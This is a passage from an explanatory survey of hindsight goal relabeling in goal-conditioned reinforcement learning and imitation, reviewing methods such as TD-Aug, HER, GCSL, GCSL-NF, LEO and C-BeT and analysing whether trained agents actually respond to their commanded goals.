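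The futures belong to the pooled policy, which can arrive at a crossing by one collector's route and leave by another's. Let M(· | s, a) be the distribution of its future states after taking action a in state s, with later states counting for less. Then

M(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) · P(· | s, a) + γ · E[M(· | s′, a′)]

where P is the distribution of the next state s′, a′ is the action after that, and E averages over both. In other words, a sample from the model is the next state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a sample from the future of that next state. This recursion lets the model predict beyond the end of a recording, because its prediction at s′ draws on the other recordings that pass through there.

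The action a′ should strictly be a new one drawn from the pooled policy. In the mazes, Lawson and colleagues instead use the next action in the same recording, which is simpler and avoids actions the data don't contain. But predictions can then pass between two recordings only where the recordings share both a place and an action. In the five-state world, this shortcut would miss the pair of state 2 and goal 4, because every recording that goes up from state 2 goes up again at the crossing. The maze recordings evidently overlap enough for the shortcut to work.

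Long-range predictions are hard to learn because little of the training signal comes from real data. With γ = 0.998, or about 500 steps ahead, the plain recursion gives recorded next states a weight of only 0.2 percent and the model's own predictions the other 99.8 percent. Lawson and colleagues' version also uses states from later in the same recording and makes its predictions from those. In their maze settings, this raises the weight of real states to about 20 percent. It introduces some bias, since each recording follows one collector and soon ends, but the generated states matched held-out long trajectories better than those from the other models they tried.

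The imitator then trains on recorded states and actions as before, but half of its goals are real states from later in the same trajectory and half come from the model. The generated goals don't produce the false labels that random goals do, because the model generates a goal for an action only as often as the pooled policy would reach that goal after the action. At the fork, a perfect model would never pair a right turn with "left end".

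Lawson and colleagues prove that, if the model is perfect and all goals are generated, this training is equivalent to the reweighting step described earlier, with Q-values that describe the pooled policy's own futures. The losses from averaging over collectors can therefore remain.

### Results in the point mazes

Lawson and colleagues tested TD-Aug on OGBench, Park and colleagues' benchmark. In its "stitch" mazes, the agent trains on recordings that cross at most four maze cells and is then tested on much longer routes. The original recordings often continued after the ball reached its goal, so they contained many idle steps. Lawson and colleagues collected new recordings that stop at the goal, and report that existing methods did about as well or slightly better with them.

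The table shows success rates in percent. The "same-trajectory model" generates extra goals without connecting recordings. The "one-step model" predicts one state at a time and feeds each prediction into the next. QRL is a value-based method that learns a distance between states.

| Maze | Plain imitation | Same-trajectory model | One-step model | TD-Aug | QRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 55 | 70 | 94 | 99 | 88 |
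| Large | 26 | 28 | 51 | 97 | 89 |
| Giant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| Teleport | 44 | 48 | 40 | 66 | 2 |
| Average | 31 | 37 | 46 | 79 | 58 |

The same-trajectory model is the most useful control because it also trains the imitator on many synthetic goals. Its average is only 6 points above plain imitation, so more varied goals from the same trajectory explain little of the gain.

However, the control's model also predicted only about 100 steps ahead, compared with 500 for TD-Aug. Lawson and colleagues chose 100 because the control did worse at longer horizons. A version of TD-Aug that uses the plain recursion at 100 steps averaged 45 percent. Connecting the recordings therefore added 8 points at equal horizons, mostly in the medium maze, where success rose from 70 to 96 percent. The much larger gains in the large and giant mazes required predictions that both connected recordings and stayed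 accurate over long distances.

Ghugare and colleagues' clustering method averaged 50 percent in these mazes, slightly more than the plain recursion. A simple rule for finding crossings was as useful as a learned model that made poor long-range predictions.

The one-step model had to track what the collector was trying to do. Given only the current state, it lost the collector's direction after the first action. Lawson and colleagues got better results by giving it four recent states, but its errors still accumulated along the route.

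The average covers three training runs, and some runs differed greatly. In the giant maze, the standard deviation was 17 points for TD-Aug and 9 for QRL, so although they tied at 54, a larger experiment could easily show either method ahead. TD-Aug's higher average than QRL comes mostly from the teleport maze, where entering a black hole sends the agent to a random exit. TD-Aug doesn't correct for luck there, so it has the same weakness as other imitators at the chute.

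Another established value-based method, GCIQL, averaged 35 percent and failed completely in the giant maze. Learning values makes stitching possible in principle but doesn't guarantee it over long distances.

### Images and robot arms

In two mazes that a simulated four-legged robot navigates from images, TD-Aug raised average success from 29 to 56 percent. To generate goals, Lawson and colleagues compressed each image into 50 numbers, and the 29 percent baseline imitated from those codes. OGBench's standard imitator scored 45 percent, so TD-Aug's gain over it was 11 points. The same-trajectory control reached 40 percent, so more of the improvement came from ordinary synthetic goals here than in the point mazes.

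Value-based methods also did well on images. Contrastive RL, which learns to distinguish states that actually follow an action from random ones, matched TD-Aug at 56 percent. HIQL, which learns values and uses intermediate states as subgoals, reached 69 percent.

For robot-arm tasks, Lawson and colleagues built new datasets in which each trajectory contains one simple step, such as moving a cube or pressing a button, while the tests require several steps. Imitation averaged 44 percent when trained on OGBench's original long trajectories and 13 percent when trained on the short ones. TD-Aug raised the average for short trajectories to 52 percent, above imitation's average for the long ones. GCIQL averaged 29 percent and HIQL 2 percent on the short trajectories.

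With three cubes, the plain recursion did slightly better than the full method, 36 percent against 31. The researchers report no same-trajectory control for these tasks, so the manipulation results don't show how much of the gain comes from connecting recordings rather than from having more goals. The gain is still large, and the short recordings contain no multi-step task that could supply extra same-trajectory goals.

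### Mixing real, random and generated goals

OGBench's value-based methods already draw some of their goals from outside the trajectory. In the configuration that Lawson and colleagues use for contrastive RL, the value function trains on future states as positive examples and random states as negative examples. Half of the policy's goals are later states from the same trajectory, and the other half are random states from the dataset.

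The policy maximizes both the learned value of its own action and the log-probability of the recorded action. For the random half of the goals, the log-probability term trains the policy to imitate actions falsely labeled as leading to the goal. The value term has to outweigh this, which is hardest for distant goals, where differences in value are small. Zhou and colleagues' results with unrelated training goals suggest that random policy goals hurt performance.

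Lawson and colleagues left that mixture unchanged and used generated goals only for the value function, in one in four of its positive examples. Average success in the point mazes rose from 4 to 36 percent. When the generated goals came from the same-trajectory model, success was 2 percent. Since the policy's goals were the same in all these runs, the improvement came from a better value function. The gain was much smaller for images, from 56 to 61 percent. In the giant maze, success reached only 1 percent.

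This result matters because contrastive RL, a value learner, didn't stitch well on its own. It learns which states followed an action in the recordings, without passing estimates from one state to the next, so it has the same missing pairs as an imitator. Random negative goals don't solve this, because they teach the learner which goals didn't follow an action in one recording, including goals that another recording could have reached.

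### Reaching an unseen goal and responding to a swapped one

A higher success rate on unseen pairs doesn't necessarily mean higher goal dependence. An imitator trained on four-cell recordings may turn correctly at a junction for every nearby goal, but not reliably for goals on the far side of the maze. TD-Aug could improve its turns for distant goals without making it any more responsive to nearby ones. And if each test start always came with the same goal, a habit could still produce the correct first turn, as it did in the seven-state world.

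Lawson and colleagues report success rates but don't compare an agent's actions under different goals in the same state. A more direct test would stop the ball at a junction and give it two nearby goals that need opposite turns, then repeat this with two distant goals. If an agent trained by plain imitation passed the near test but failed the far one, it would be using its goal but wouldn't know the route to distant goals. If it failed both, it would be ignoring its goal, which is the problem hindsight relabeling is suspected of causing.

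The fork also shows a limit of generated goals that the mazes don't test. TD-Aug adds combinations that no single recording contains, but it doesn't make rare choices more common. If the collecting policy goes to the door 95 percent of the time, the pooled policy does too, so 95 percent of the generated goals are the door's end. The scene and goal remain just as correlated, and reading the goal still helps only a little.

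Random goals do break the correlation between the goal and the door's position. They are drawn from layouts with the door on either side, so the goal is "left end" half the time wherever the door is. If the recordings with the door on the right include a few left turns, a value learner can use them to learn how to reach the left end. Without those turns, it has little evidence about what turning left does there. A network might still infer from the other layout that turning left leads to the left end, but the penalty in Actionable Models works against that inference by lowering the value of the left turn, since it is absent from those recordings.

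## Agents that collect their own training data

Unlike an agent that learns from a fixed dataset, an agent that collects its own data can add a left turn that nobody recorded, but only if something makes it turn left.

### The loop and its two directions

HER and GCSL repeat the same cycle. The program commands a goal, the agent acts, and the program relabels the recording and updates the policy. The updated policy then receives the next command. The training data therefore comes from earlier versions of the agent, and the achieved goals change as the agent learns.

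Suppose that, at the fork, the program names each end half the time, regardless of where the door is. The agent always obeys when told to go to the door's end. When told to go to the other end, it sometimes obeys and otherwise goes to the door. The table shows how much information the achieved goal then adds about the turn. In the last column, the agent also picks a side at random in 20 percent of episodes.

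| Share of commands away from the door that the agent obeys | Gain from reading the achieved goal | Gain with 20 percent random turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| 10% | 0.29 bits | 0.58 bits |
| 20% | 0.47 bits | 0.68 bits |
| 50% | 0.81 bits | 0.88 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An agent that follows a tenth of these commands turns away from the door in 5 percent of all episodes, so its data contain the same 0.29 bits as before. If the next policy learns from those exceptions and follows half of the commands, its data will contain 0.81 bits, and the policy after that would gain even more from using the goal. A policy that imitated the data exactly would follow every command after one round.

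The loop can also get stuck. If a goal-blind agent always walks to the door's end, relabeling records every walk as a success, and nothing in the data favours a different policy. Varying the commands doesn't help, because they don't affect what this agent does. Random turns keep producing exceptions whatever the agent has learned so far, which helps, though a network won't necessarily learn from them.

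### HER's robot-arm experiments

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested HER on a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm moves a box across a table with its fingers locked. In sliding, it hits a puck hard enough to slide to a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, it lifts a box to a target in the air. The goal is always a position for the object. The program drew the object's starting position and the target at random, discarding only pairs in which the object was already at its target, so the starting scene gave almost no information about the goal.

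Without HER, the underlying algorithm, DDPG, solved none of the three tasks. A version with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states made some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. On the bit-flipping problem, a value learner could solve patterns of up to 13 bits without HER and up to about 50 bits with it.

These results are mainly about learning from rare rewards, but they are also good evidence of goal use, because agents that ignored the goal could not have been near-perfect. In pushing, the target could be anywhere in a square 30 cm wide, and a trial succeeded if the box ended within 7 cm of it. A policy that always left the box at the best fixed spot would succeed at most about a fifth of the time. In pick-and-place, where the target's height also varied, it would succeed about one time in twenty.

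The goal was also easy to use, because the policy received the target's position relative to the object, which is the direction and distance the object still had to travel. Extracting the same information from a picture or a sentence is harder. The commands were independent of the scene, so the experiments don't show what HER would have learned if the commands had been predictable from it.

In a further test, every episode had the same goal. HER still did much better than plain DDPG, but a policy that ignored the goal could get a perfect score on this test. Agents learned faster when trained on several goals, even if they would need only one.

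### What the commanded goals contribute

The "final", "future" and "episode" relabeling rules all solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, whatever the number k of relabeled copies, but only "future" came close to solving sliding. The "random" rule did worst, although it weakens the link between scene and goal more than the others do. It takes goals from other episodes, and the current episode usually missed those goals. The rule therefore produces many failures and few successes, and weakening the link helps little when the agent has so few examples of how to reach a goal.

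Performance also fell when there was too much relabeling, with k above 8. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute this to the small share of examples that still had their commanded goal. That share is one in nine at k = 8 and would be one in seventeen at k = 16.

Commanded goals could matter because they record failures, or because they come from the same distribution as the test goals, which the agent may not yet be able to reach. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, and every version kept at least some commanded goals. Q-learning collapsed on Chebotar and colleagues' robots when it used only goals from the same trajectory, which suggests that the failures are important.

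While collecting data, the HER agent took a completely random action 20 percent of the time and added a little noise to its other actions. If the random actions chose each side of the fork equally often, this exploration would keep the data there near the right-hand column of the table.

### GCSL's online experiments

GCSL has neither of HER's safeguards against a habit of ignoring the goal. It drops the commanded goals from its training data, and Ghosh and colleagues used random actions only for the first 10,000 steps. After that, the agent always took its policy's most probable action. Ghosh and colleagues name limited exploration as a weakness of GCSL.

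GCSL keeps all its old recordings, so new episodes dilute the early ones but never remove them. With episodes of 50 steps, 10,000 steps make 200 episodes. If the agent spent them at the fork, about 100 would turn away from the door. Suppose the policy then began to ignore the goal and always chose the door. When the data reached 2,000 episodes, the ones that turned away would make up 5 percent of it, and the gain from using the goal would be 0.29 bits. At 10,000 episodes, they would make up 1 percent, and the gain would be 0.08 bits.

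This did not happen in the five tasks Ghosh and colleagues tried, which were moving between rooms, pushing a block with a robot arm, landing a rocket, opening a door to a given angle, and turning a valve with a three-fingered claw. The program chose the commanded goals uniformly from the configurations the agent could reach, which requires knowing them in advance. The researchers compared GCSL with TD3-HER, a value learner with relabeling, and PPO, a standard method that learns only from commanded goals. GCSL ended much closer to its goals than either method on the block and valve tasks, and slightly closer on the rocket task. PPO was slightly better on the door task.

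The comparison with HER is not entirely even. Only 10 percent of TD3-HER's training examples kept their commanded goal, and in the 2017 experiments performance began to fall when the share dropped below about that level. Half of the examples used the next state as the goal, which teaches little about reaching distant goals. The 2017 tasks were different, though, so keeping more commanded goals might not have helped.

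Two variations show how collecting its own data helps the agent. When all the data came from uniformly random actions, the agent learned much more slowly, so it was collecting more useful data as it improved. When the learner kept only the latest 10,000 steps, it still improved, though more slowly. The initial random data had by then been discarded, so the varied commands were probably producing enough different outcomes by themselves. They could do so only if the policy already responded to the commands.

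The final distances therefore suggest that the agents used their goals. In pushing, for example, the block and gripper always started in the same corner while the targets covered the whole area, so no single fixed behavior could have worked for all of them. But because the start was fixed, the opening scene could not predict the goal. The experiments show that the loop can work in the easier case, where commands vary and the scene gives no hint of the goal.

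### When the object never moves

In tasks with objects, the scene again hints at the goal. An untrained arm rarely touches the block. When it misses, the block stays where it started, and relabeling sets the goal to that position, which the agent can see. The scene then completely determines the relabeled goal, and every action that left the block alone counts as a success.

If all the recordings are like this, reading the goal adds no information. If the arm moves the block in 5 percent of episodes, the label shows whether the arm will touch the block, which is worth 0.29 bits by the same calculation as at the fork. In those episodes, the label also carries information about where to push. But a network can fit the other 95 percent of the data by leaving the block alone.

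Those recordings are correct, because an arm should leave a block alone if it is already at its target, but tests rarely include that case. Pick-and-place was an extreme case, since every target was in the air and an arm that couldn't grasp left the box on the table. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train a policy for it until they started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that placing some of the targets on the table also worked. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) reports a rerun of HER's tasks without starting the box in the gripper. Plain HER always failed on one task, apparently pick-and-place.

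*Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes relabeling only the episodes in which the agent affected the object. An object's movement doesn't show that the agent affected it. In the paper's air-hockey task, gravity pulls the puck toward the agent's side, so it moves even if the agent does nothing. Ordinary relabeling then treats every miss as a successful shot at the bottom of the table, where no commanded goal lies.

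Their test asks whether the object would have behaved differently if something else had been absent. Let s be the current state and s without i the same state with object i removed. Object i interacts with object j if

p(next state of j | s) ≠ p(next state of j | s without i)

No one can observe the second situation directly, so a network learns to predict the next state with any chosen objects masked out. If masking out object i makes the observed outcome much less likely, the program records an interaction. Another network learns to predict the result of this test, so the program doesn't have to run it for every pair of objects.

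The masked predictions need examples in which objects are missing, and the robot tasks had none. Chuck and colleagues simulated them by finding moments when an object moved just as its own state predicted. Probably nothing else was affecting the object at those moments, so the program could treat other objects as absent. Interactions occurred in as few as 0.01 percent of steps, so they also trained the network on steps that probably contained one far more often than such steps occurred.

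The filter, called HInt, looks for a chain of interactions from the agent's action to the target object, such as an action that moves the gripper, which then moves the block. If it finds one, it picks a relabeled goal from the moments when the agent's influence had reached the object. If not, it adds no relabeled copy, but the original recording stays in the data with its commanded goal. In tasks with extra obstacles, a simpler check for direct contact between the gripper and the object worked more reliably.

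On test sets where half the examples were interactions, the better of two versions of the detector had error rates of 5.1 percent for the robot arm, 7.2 percent for a simulated kitchen and 11.3 percent for air hockey, compared with 6.2, 19.7 and 14.3 percent for the best earlier methods. When Chuck and colleagues added the filter to HER, agents learned at least as efficiently as with existing methods, and up to four times as efficiently, across ten variants of four kinds of task. Detected interactions worked about as well as true contacts from the simulator.

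"Four times" refers to environment steps. The detector takes computing time, and a run of fixed length took 1.4 to 2.7 times as long as one with ordinary HER. When the simulator supplied the contacts, filtering added little or no time.

Chuck and colleagues also plotted 3,000 goals relative to the object's starting place. Ordinary relabeled goals included many right at the start. Filtering removed most of these and brought the distribution closer to that of the commanded goals, which confirms that the filter repairs the labels as intended. The learning curves show that agents learn faster with the filter, but the researchers did not test whether equally skilled agents differ in how much they respond to a changed goal.

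The filter would not help at the fork. The agent's turn always determines where it ends up, so every episode passes the filter, including the 95 percent that end at the door. Filtering by interaction removes labels that the agent had no part in producing, but it does not change the agent's habits.

### Learning from the missed command

*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) addresses those habits by restoring the originally commanded goals to GCSL's training. Its method, GCSL-NF (for "negative feedback"), trains a network to estimate the probability that an action will bring the agent close to a goal by the end of the episode. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

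Each trajectory trains the network on both an achieved goal and the commanded goal. For the achieved goal, the recorded action gets a target of 1, while an extra term pulls the estimates for all actions toward 0. For the commanded goal, the target is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the final state is to that goal. Early actions get less weight in training on the commanded goal because they had less effect on where the agent ended up.

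Suppose the agent is told "left end" but goes right. The right turn gets a target of 1 for "right end" and a target near 0 for "left end". After enough such failures, the estimate for turning right under "left end" should fall below the estimate for turning left, and the agent will turn left, perhaps for the first time. This could change the behavior of the agent in the top row of the table, which ordinary relabeling never would.

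The method has no external reward, so it must learn what "similar" means. A second network learns to predict whether two states lie within a few steps of each other in the same trajectory. In a world of four rooms, it learned that two points on opposite sides of a wall are far apart, even though their coordinates are close. It can still confuse places that look alike.

To test the self-confirming loop, Zhang and colleagues pretrained policies to move right, then gave them goals throughout an open area. GCSL and Weighted GCSL never overcame this bias. GCSL-NF recovered almost completely, as did contrastive RL, which also learns from states that an action did not lead to. The policies that kept the bias had become nearly deterministic almost immediately, while the others tried more varied actions for a time before recovering.

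HER with a deep Q-network also stayed stuck, even though HER stores failed commands. An actor-critic version partly recovered, but results varied widely between runs. Zhang and colleagues explain that failures dominate the reward when a policy starts out so badly wrong. That explanation is incomplete, because HER also gets successes from relabeled goals. Storing the commanded goal evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent recovers, at least in this one simple environment.

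Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the example of the stubborn agent at the fork. It measures how close the agents got to varied goals, so a policy that always moved right would score badly. But the researchers imposed the bias in every state, whereas a habit of walking to doors depends on the layout. They also didn't report a test that changes the goal while keeping the state fixed.

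In another test, all commanded goals were in one room for 20,000 episodes, then in the diagonally opposite room. Every method got worse at the switch. GCSL-NF returned to its earlier level, while GCSL remained the weakest throughout. Plain relabeling counted trajectories that still ended in the old room as successes for old-room goals, but they counted as failures under the new commands.

Zhang and colleagues also removed each kind of feedback in turn, in a task with an obstacle and no random data at the start. The agent got stuck with only achieved goals and improved slowly with only commanded goals. Using both worked best, and the commanded goals contributed more as training went on. Without initial random data, this test is harder than the one Ghosh and colleagues gave GCSL, so the results don't contradict theirs.

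On ordinary benchmarks, GCSL-NF matched or beat the other methods in five tasks with discrete actions. The comparisons with HER need some caution because HER with DDPG failed to learn a continuous pushing task, although the same combination had solved a pushing task almost perfectly in 2017. The training length or settings may have differed.

An agent can use part of its goal and neglect the rest. In two tasks, the goal specified both a position and zero velocity. Contrastive RL reached the position but tended to neglect the velocity, because position alone was usually enough to distinguish the true future state from random ones. GCSL-NF learned both. The contrastive agent would have passed a test that swapped only the goal positions.

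### Updating every goal at once

Matthews and colleagues call their revival of all-goals updating Learning Everything all at Once (LEO). The network takes only the state as input and outputs a value for every combination of goal and action. To act, the agent looks up the values for its commanded goal.

The network in this design has no goal input to ignore, since the command only selects which of the network's outputs to use. The policy could still be goal-blind at the fork if the agent had never turned left, because no update would then include the result of a left turn.

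Matthews and colleagues tested LEO on Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode. They defined 512 goals, such as holding five pieces of wood or standing next to a furnace. Updating all 512 slowed training by only 34 percent compared with updating one. Relabeling every recording 512 times was 264 times slower than LEO. HER improved its base algorithm only slightly in this game, while LEO improved it considerably.

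However, LEO often did worse than simpler methods on easy goals. Because it has to produce values for every goal at once, it can't devote its whole network to the goal it has been given. Dual LEO therefore combines it with an ordinary goal-conditioned network. One version chooses actions by averaging the two networks' values, and another trains a PPO policy to copy LEO's choices. The PPO version had the highest success rate by a wide margin.

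The feedback loop helped with the goal of collecting one piece of coal. The ordinary network never learned this goal by itself. LEO learned from coal that the agent picked up while pursuing other goals, and it could soon collect coal when given that goal, though not reliably. Those successes gave the ordinary network examples to learn from, and it became much better at the task than LEO.

On a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, PPO did fairly well without relabeling, and LEO did worse than HER. Updating every goal helps more the less often the agent reaches the goals it is given.

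The success rates are weaker evidence of goal use than the number of goals suggests. The combined agent that averages values reached "one piece of wood" in all its attempts and "nine pieces" in 90 percent. But a goal counts as soon as the agent achieves it, so an agent that ignored its goal and kept gathering wood until it had nine pieces would also achieve every smaller number. Success on goals that require opposing behaviour is better evidence, and Matthews and colleagues note that Craftax has many such goals. They did not measure how actions change when only the commanded goal changes.

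### Choosing which goals to command

Researchers also have to decide which goals the agent should attempt. Ghosh and colleagues drew goals uniformly from all reachable goals. Matthews and colleagues drew them uniformly from the goals the agent had already achieved, which avoids wasting episodes on impossible ones. When they removed this restriction, LEO's lead over the other methods on the full game grew. This makes sense because a method that learns only about the goal it was told to reach gains little from an episode in which that goal is unreachable.

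Choosing goals uniformly is simple with a list of 512 goals, but not when the goals are images or continuous positions. An agent that picks its goals from past experience will then mostly pick places it visits often. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by estimating the density p of each visited state and weighting the state by p raised to a negative power, so that rare states count for more. It then fits a generative model to the weighted states and draws new commands from it. If an agent has reached one place 95 times and another 5 times, a power of −1 makes the two equally likely as commands, and a power of −0.5 gives the rarer one a share of about 19 percent.

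This weighting spreads practice over more places, so it can speed up learning and widen the range of achieved goals. But it doesn't necessarily weaken the link between scene and goal. At the fork, the door is on each side half the time, so an agent that always walks to the door reaches both ends equally often over all episodes, and the weighting has nothing to correct. The imbalance appears only when the program counts outcomes separately for each door position.

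## Robots and game agents trained on recordings of people

A program can make an agent turn left at random or send it to places it has rarely visited, but it has less control over a person with a joystick. People pull handles and press buttons because they see them, so the outcomes in their recordings may depend on the layout as much as those of the door-seeking agent at the fork.

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers mostly used hindsight labels to study recordings of people moving robot arms or playing Minecraft. Work from 2025 and 2026 concerns robots that take instructions in words. Some of those instructions are hindsight descriptions, and others name the task the operator set out to do. A finding about one kind of label may not hold for the other.

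### Learning from play

Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, recorded people steering a simulated robot arm in virtual reality with no assigned task. The arm faced a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons. The researchers expected play to produce many outcomes from similar scenes, because people following their curiosity try different things, and different ways of doing the same thing, instead of repeating one task from a standard start as they would in a demonstration. Nobody resets the desk between activities, so each one begins wherever the last one ended.

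But Lynch and colleagues also valued play because people know what objects are for, which makes it more useful than random movement. Their example is that people who see a button tend to press it, which is a correlation between layout and goal. In their account, the operator looks at the scene, imagines a state to reach next, and picks one of the ways to get there. The scene could largely determine what the operator imagines. They partly exclude this by assuming that the operator doesn't play with only one object, an assumption they call "likely brittle" for an agent that keeps learning over its lifetime.

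For relabeling, the program picks a random short window of the recording, takes its last observation as the goal, and trains the policy to give a high probability to each recorded action, given the current observation and that goal. In the main method, a window has 32 steps at 30 steps a second, so the goal is at most about a second away. An image taken a second later shows where the arm went, so the goal helps the policy predict the recorded actions even if the operator always ends up opening the drawer. However, the policy might learn to use the goal only to infer the arm's next position, which is of little use to someone who wants a different object moved.

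The simpler of their two learners is plain imitation with these goals. The other, Play-LMP, also gives the policy a "plan", because people may reach the same goal in several ways, and a policy that averages them may match none. During training, one network summarizes the whole window as a plan z, and a second network tries to predict z from the first and last states alone. The loss is

action loss + β · KL(plan from the whole window ‖ plan from the two end states)

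where β sets how strongly training pulls the two plan distributions together. At test time only the second network is available, and it proposes a new plan about once a second. Information about the goal therefore reaches the policy by two routes, so a goal-swap test has to change the plan as well as the goal.

Lynch and colleagues measured variety by dividing the positions of the block, door, drawer and buttons into bins and counting the distinct combinations in each recording. In 90 minutes, play covered 4.2 times as many combinations as demonstrations of 18 tasks, and 14.4 times as many as random movement. This supports the claim that play covers more of the environment, but it doesn't measure how many outcomes follow from one scene. A person who did the obvious thing in each of a thousand arrangements would also get a high count.

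Play-LMP then attempted the 18 tasks, each specified by the final state of a demonstration it hadn't seen. It succeeded 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.3 percent for 18 separate policies, each trained on 100 demonstrations of one task. When trained on only 30 minutes of play, it succeeded 71.8 percent of the time. Both kinds of policy received exact object positions in this comparison. The single-task policies didn't need a goal input, so the gap between them and Play-LMP doesn't show whether Play-LMP used its goal.

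According to their descriptions, six of the 18 tasks start with the block lying flat on the desk, including rotating it left, rotating it right, and putting it on a shelf. A goal-blind policy that completed one of these six per attempt could average at most 13/18, or 72 percent, over all the tasks. Play-LMP averaged 85.5 percent, so it was probably using its goal, at least in a single room where the play was reasonably balanced. Lynch and colleagues didn't train a goal-blind policy on the play data, which would have been a more direct comparison.

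A follow-up, *PLATO* (2022), calls plain imitation of relabeled play "quite effective" but picks its windows differently. It replaces uniformly drawn windows of one or two seconds with object interactions, which can be longer and vary in length. The idea resembles Chuck and colleagues' filter for agents that collect their own data.

### The same recordings with and without a goal

*From Play to Policy* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared a goal-conditioned policy with a goal-blind one. The paper builds on the Behavior Transformer, an imitation model with no goal input. That model groups the recorded actions into clusters. To select an action, it chooses a cluster and adds a small correction, so it can choose between two sensible movements instead of averaging them. The paper's Conditional Behavior Transformer (C-BeT) adds a goal input. During training, the goal consists of observations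 from later in the same recording.

For the real-robot test, volunteers used a robot arm to play with a toy kitchen for about four and a half hours. The researchers told them which objects they could use and where the pot could go, but not what to do. At test time, the arm started from a neutral position and received goal images for one of four tasks.

| Policy | Turn a knob | Open the oven | Open the microwave | Move the pot | Total |
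|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-blind | 5 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12 of 50 |
| Goal input, no action clusters | 1 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 13 of 50 |
| C-BeT | 3 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 24 of 50 |

The goal-blind policy tended to open the oven, so a test of that task alone would have made the goal seem fairly unimportant. On the microwave and the pot, it succeeded in 1 of 20 trials, while C-BeT succeeded in 12. This comparison is close to a goal-swap test because the arm always started from the same position, and C-BeT clearly passes it for those two objects.

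The middle row is harder to interpret. Its policy was trained on the same recordings and received a goal as input, yet it had only one more success than the goal-blind policy. It opened the microwave more often, so it may well have used its goal but lacked the skill to move the pot.

The policy failed with the knobs for another reason. A separately trained network compressed the camera images before the policy saw them, and Cui and colleagues found that they could identify a knob's state from the compressed images no better than chance. The policy therefore got no information about the knob from the goal image, which is the kind of information loss that Hyeon and colleagues describe.

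Cui and colleagues also used a simulated kitchen with 566 human recordings. In each recording, a person did four of seven possible tasks. Here a policy's score is the number of the four commanded tasks it completes. The goal-blind policy scored 1.77 and C-BeT scored 2.80. Several goal-conditioned methods did worse than the goal-blind policy, including plain relabeled imitation at 0.74, GoFAR at 1.24 and Play-LMP at 0.04.

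Those low scores don't show that the methods ignored their goals, because an agent that completed four tasks without regard to its goal would score higher. Any two sets of four tasks out of seven share at least one task, so that agent would score at least 1, and it would average 16/7, or about 2.3, if it picked its tasks at random. An agent that scored 0.74 was therefore mostly failing to finish tasks. C-BeT's score of 2.80 is also a little less impressive, because it is only half a task above what a skilled agent that ignored its goal might get.

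Hindsight labels did not limit C-BeT's performance. When the researchers replaced the future observations with task labels made by people, C-BeT scored 2.75 in the simulated kitchen, about the same as before.

### When terrain gives the task away

The video game Minecraft has several types of landscape, called biomes, such as plains, forest and desert. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, used biomes to build a setup very like the fork. An agent had two tasks, collecting logs and hunting sheep. In one environment, both took place on green plains. In the other, every sheep hunt took place on a snowy plain, so the agent could tell its task from the ground. The two kinds of plain have similar terrain, so hunting was about equally difficult on both.

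An ordinary goal-conditioned imitator had a significantly higher success rate when the snow revealed the task and so it needed the goal less. To test whether that agent used its goal at all, someone would have to command it to hunt sheep on the green plains.

Cai and colleagues created this correlation deliberately, and they don't claim that terrain predicts the goal in Minecraft generally. The problem they describe is that Minecraft scenes from different tasks look so alike that a policy has to learn different behaviour for similar views, whereas in Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, the scene usually identifies the task.

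Cai and colleagues generated their training data with VPT (Video PreTraining), a model that had learned to imitate 70,000 hours of videos of people playing and takes no goal as input. They let VPT play, kept the episodes that achieved any goal on their list, and labeled each in hindsight with the goal it achieved.

Besides success, they measured precision, the number of times the agent achieved the commanded goal divided by the number of times it achieved any listed goal. This is useful because an agent that ignores its goal can't raise its precision by being more skilled. Whatever its habits, the goals' shares of its achievements add up to 1, so with four goals tested equally often, its average precision should be about 25 percent.

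With the goal input removed, the policy averaged 26 percent precision and 25 percent success on four tasks in the plains. It collected wood in 44 percent of the wood trials but killed a pig in only 11 percent of the pig trials. Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because trees are more common than animals. Their full method reached 55 percent success, and a version with added memory reached 65 percent success and 67 percent precision. These agents were clearly using the goal, though a third of the goals that the version with memory achieved were not the ones it had been given.

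Part of the gain came from how the goal enters the network. The usual approach processes the image first and attaches the goal afterwards. Cai and colleagues' "goal-sensitive backbone" brings the goal into six successive stages of image processing. At each stage,

output = σ(goal features) ⊙ image features + input

where σ squeezes each goal feature into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each channel of the image features by its own number. The goal can thus turn a channel up or down before the network has decided what matters in the image. In a flat landscape with many kinds of animal, this change raised success by 26 points and precision by 22. The recordings and labels stayed the same, so a network can leave some of the information in its goal labels unused simply because of its design.

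### Amplifying the goal with classifier-free guidance

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) turned VPT into an agent that takes goals by training it further on 54 million frames of gameplay, about a month's worth. People hired to play, sometimes with a set task such as building a house, produced 39 million of these frames, and VPT agents generated the rest.

The goals are hindsight labels. The program picks random moments in a recording and labels each step with the next chosen moment as its goal, so the goal changes several times within one sequence. MineCLIP, a model that matches Minecraft videos with text, turns the 16 frames leading up to each chosen moment into a numerical code that serves as the goal. A second, small network translates written instructions into such codes, so people can command the agent in words even though the policy trained only on video goals.

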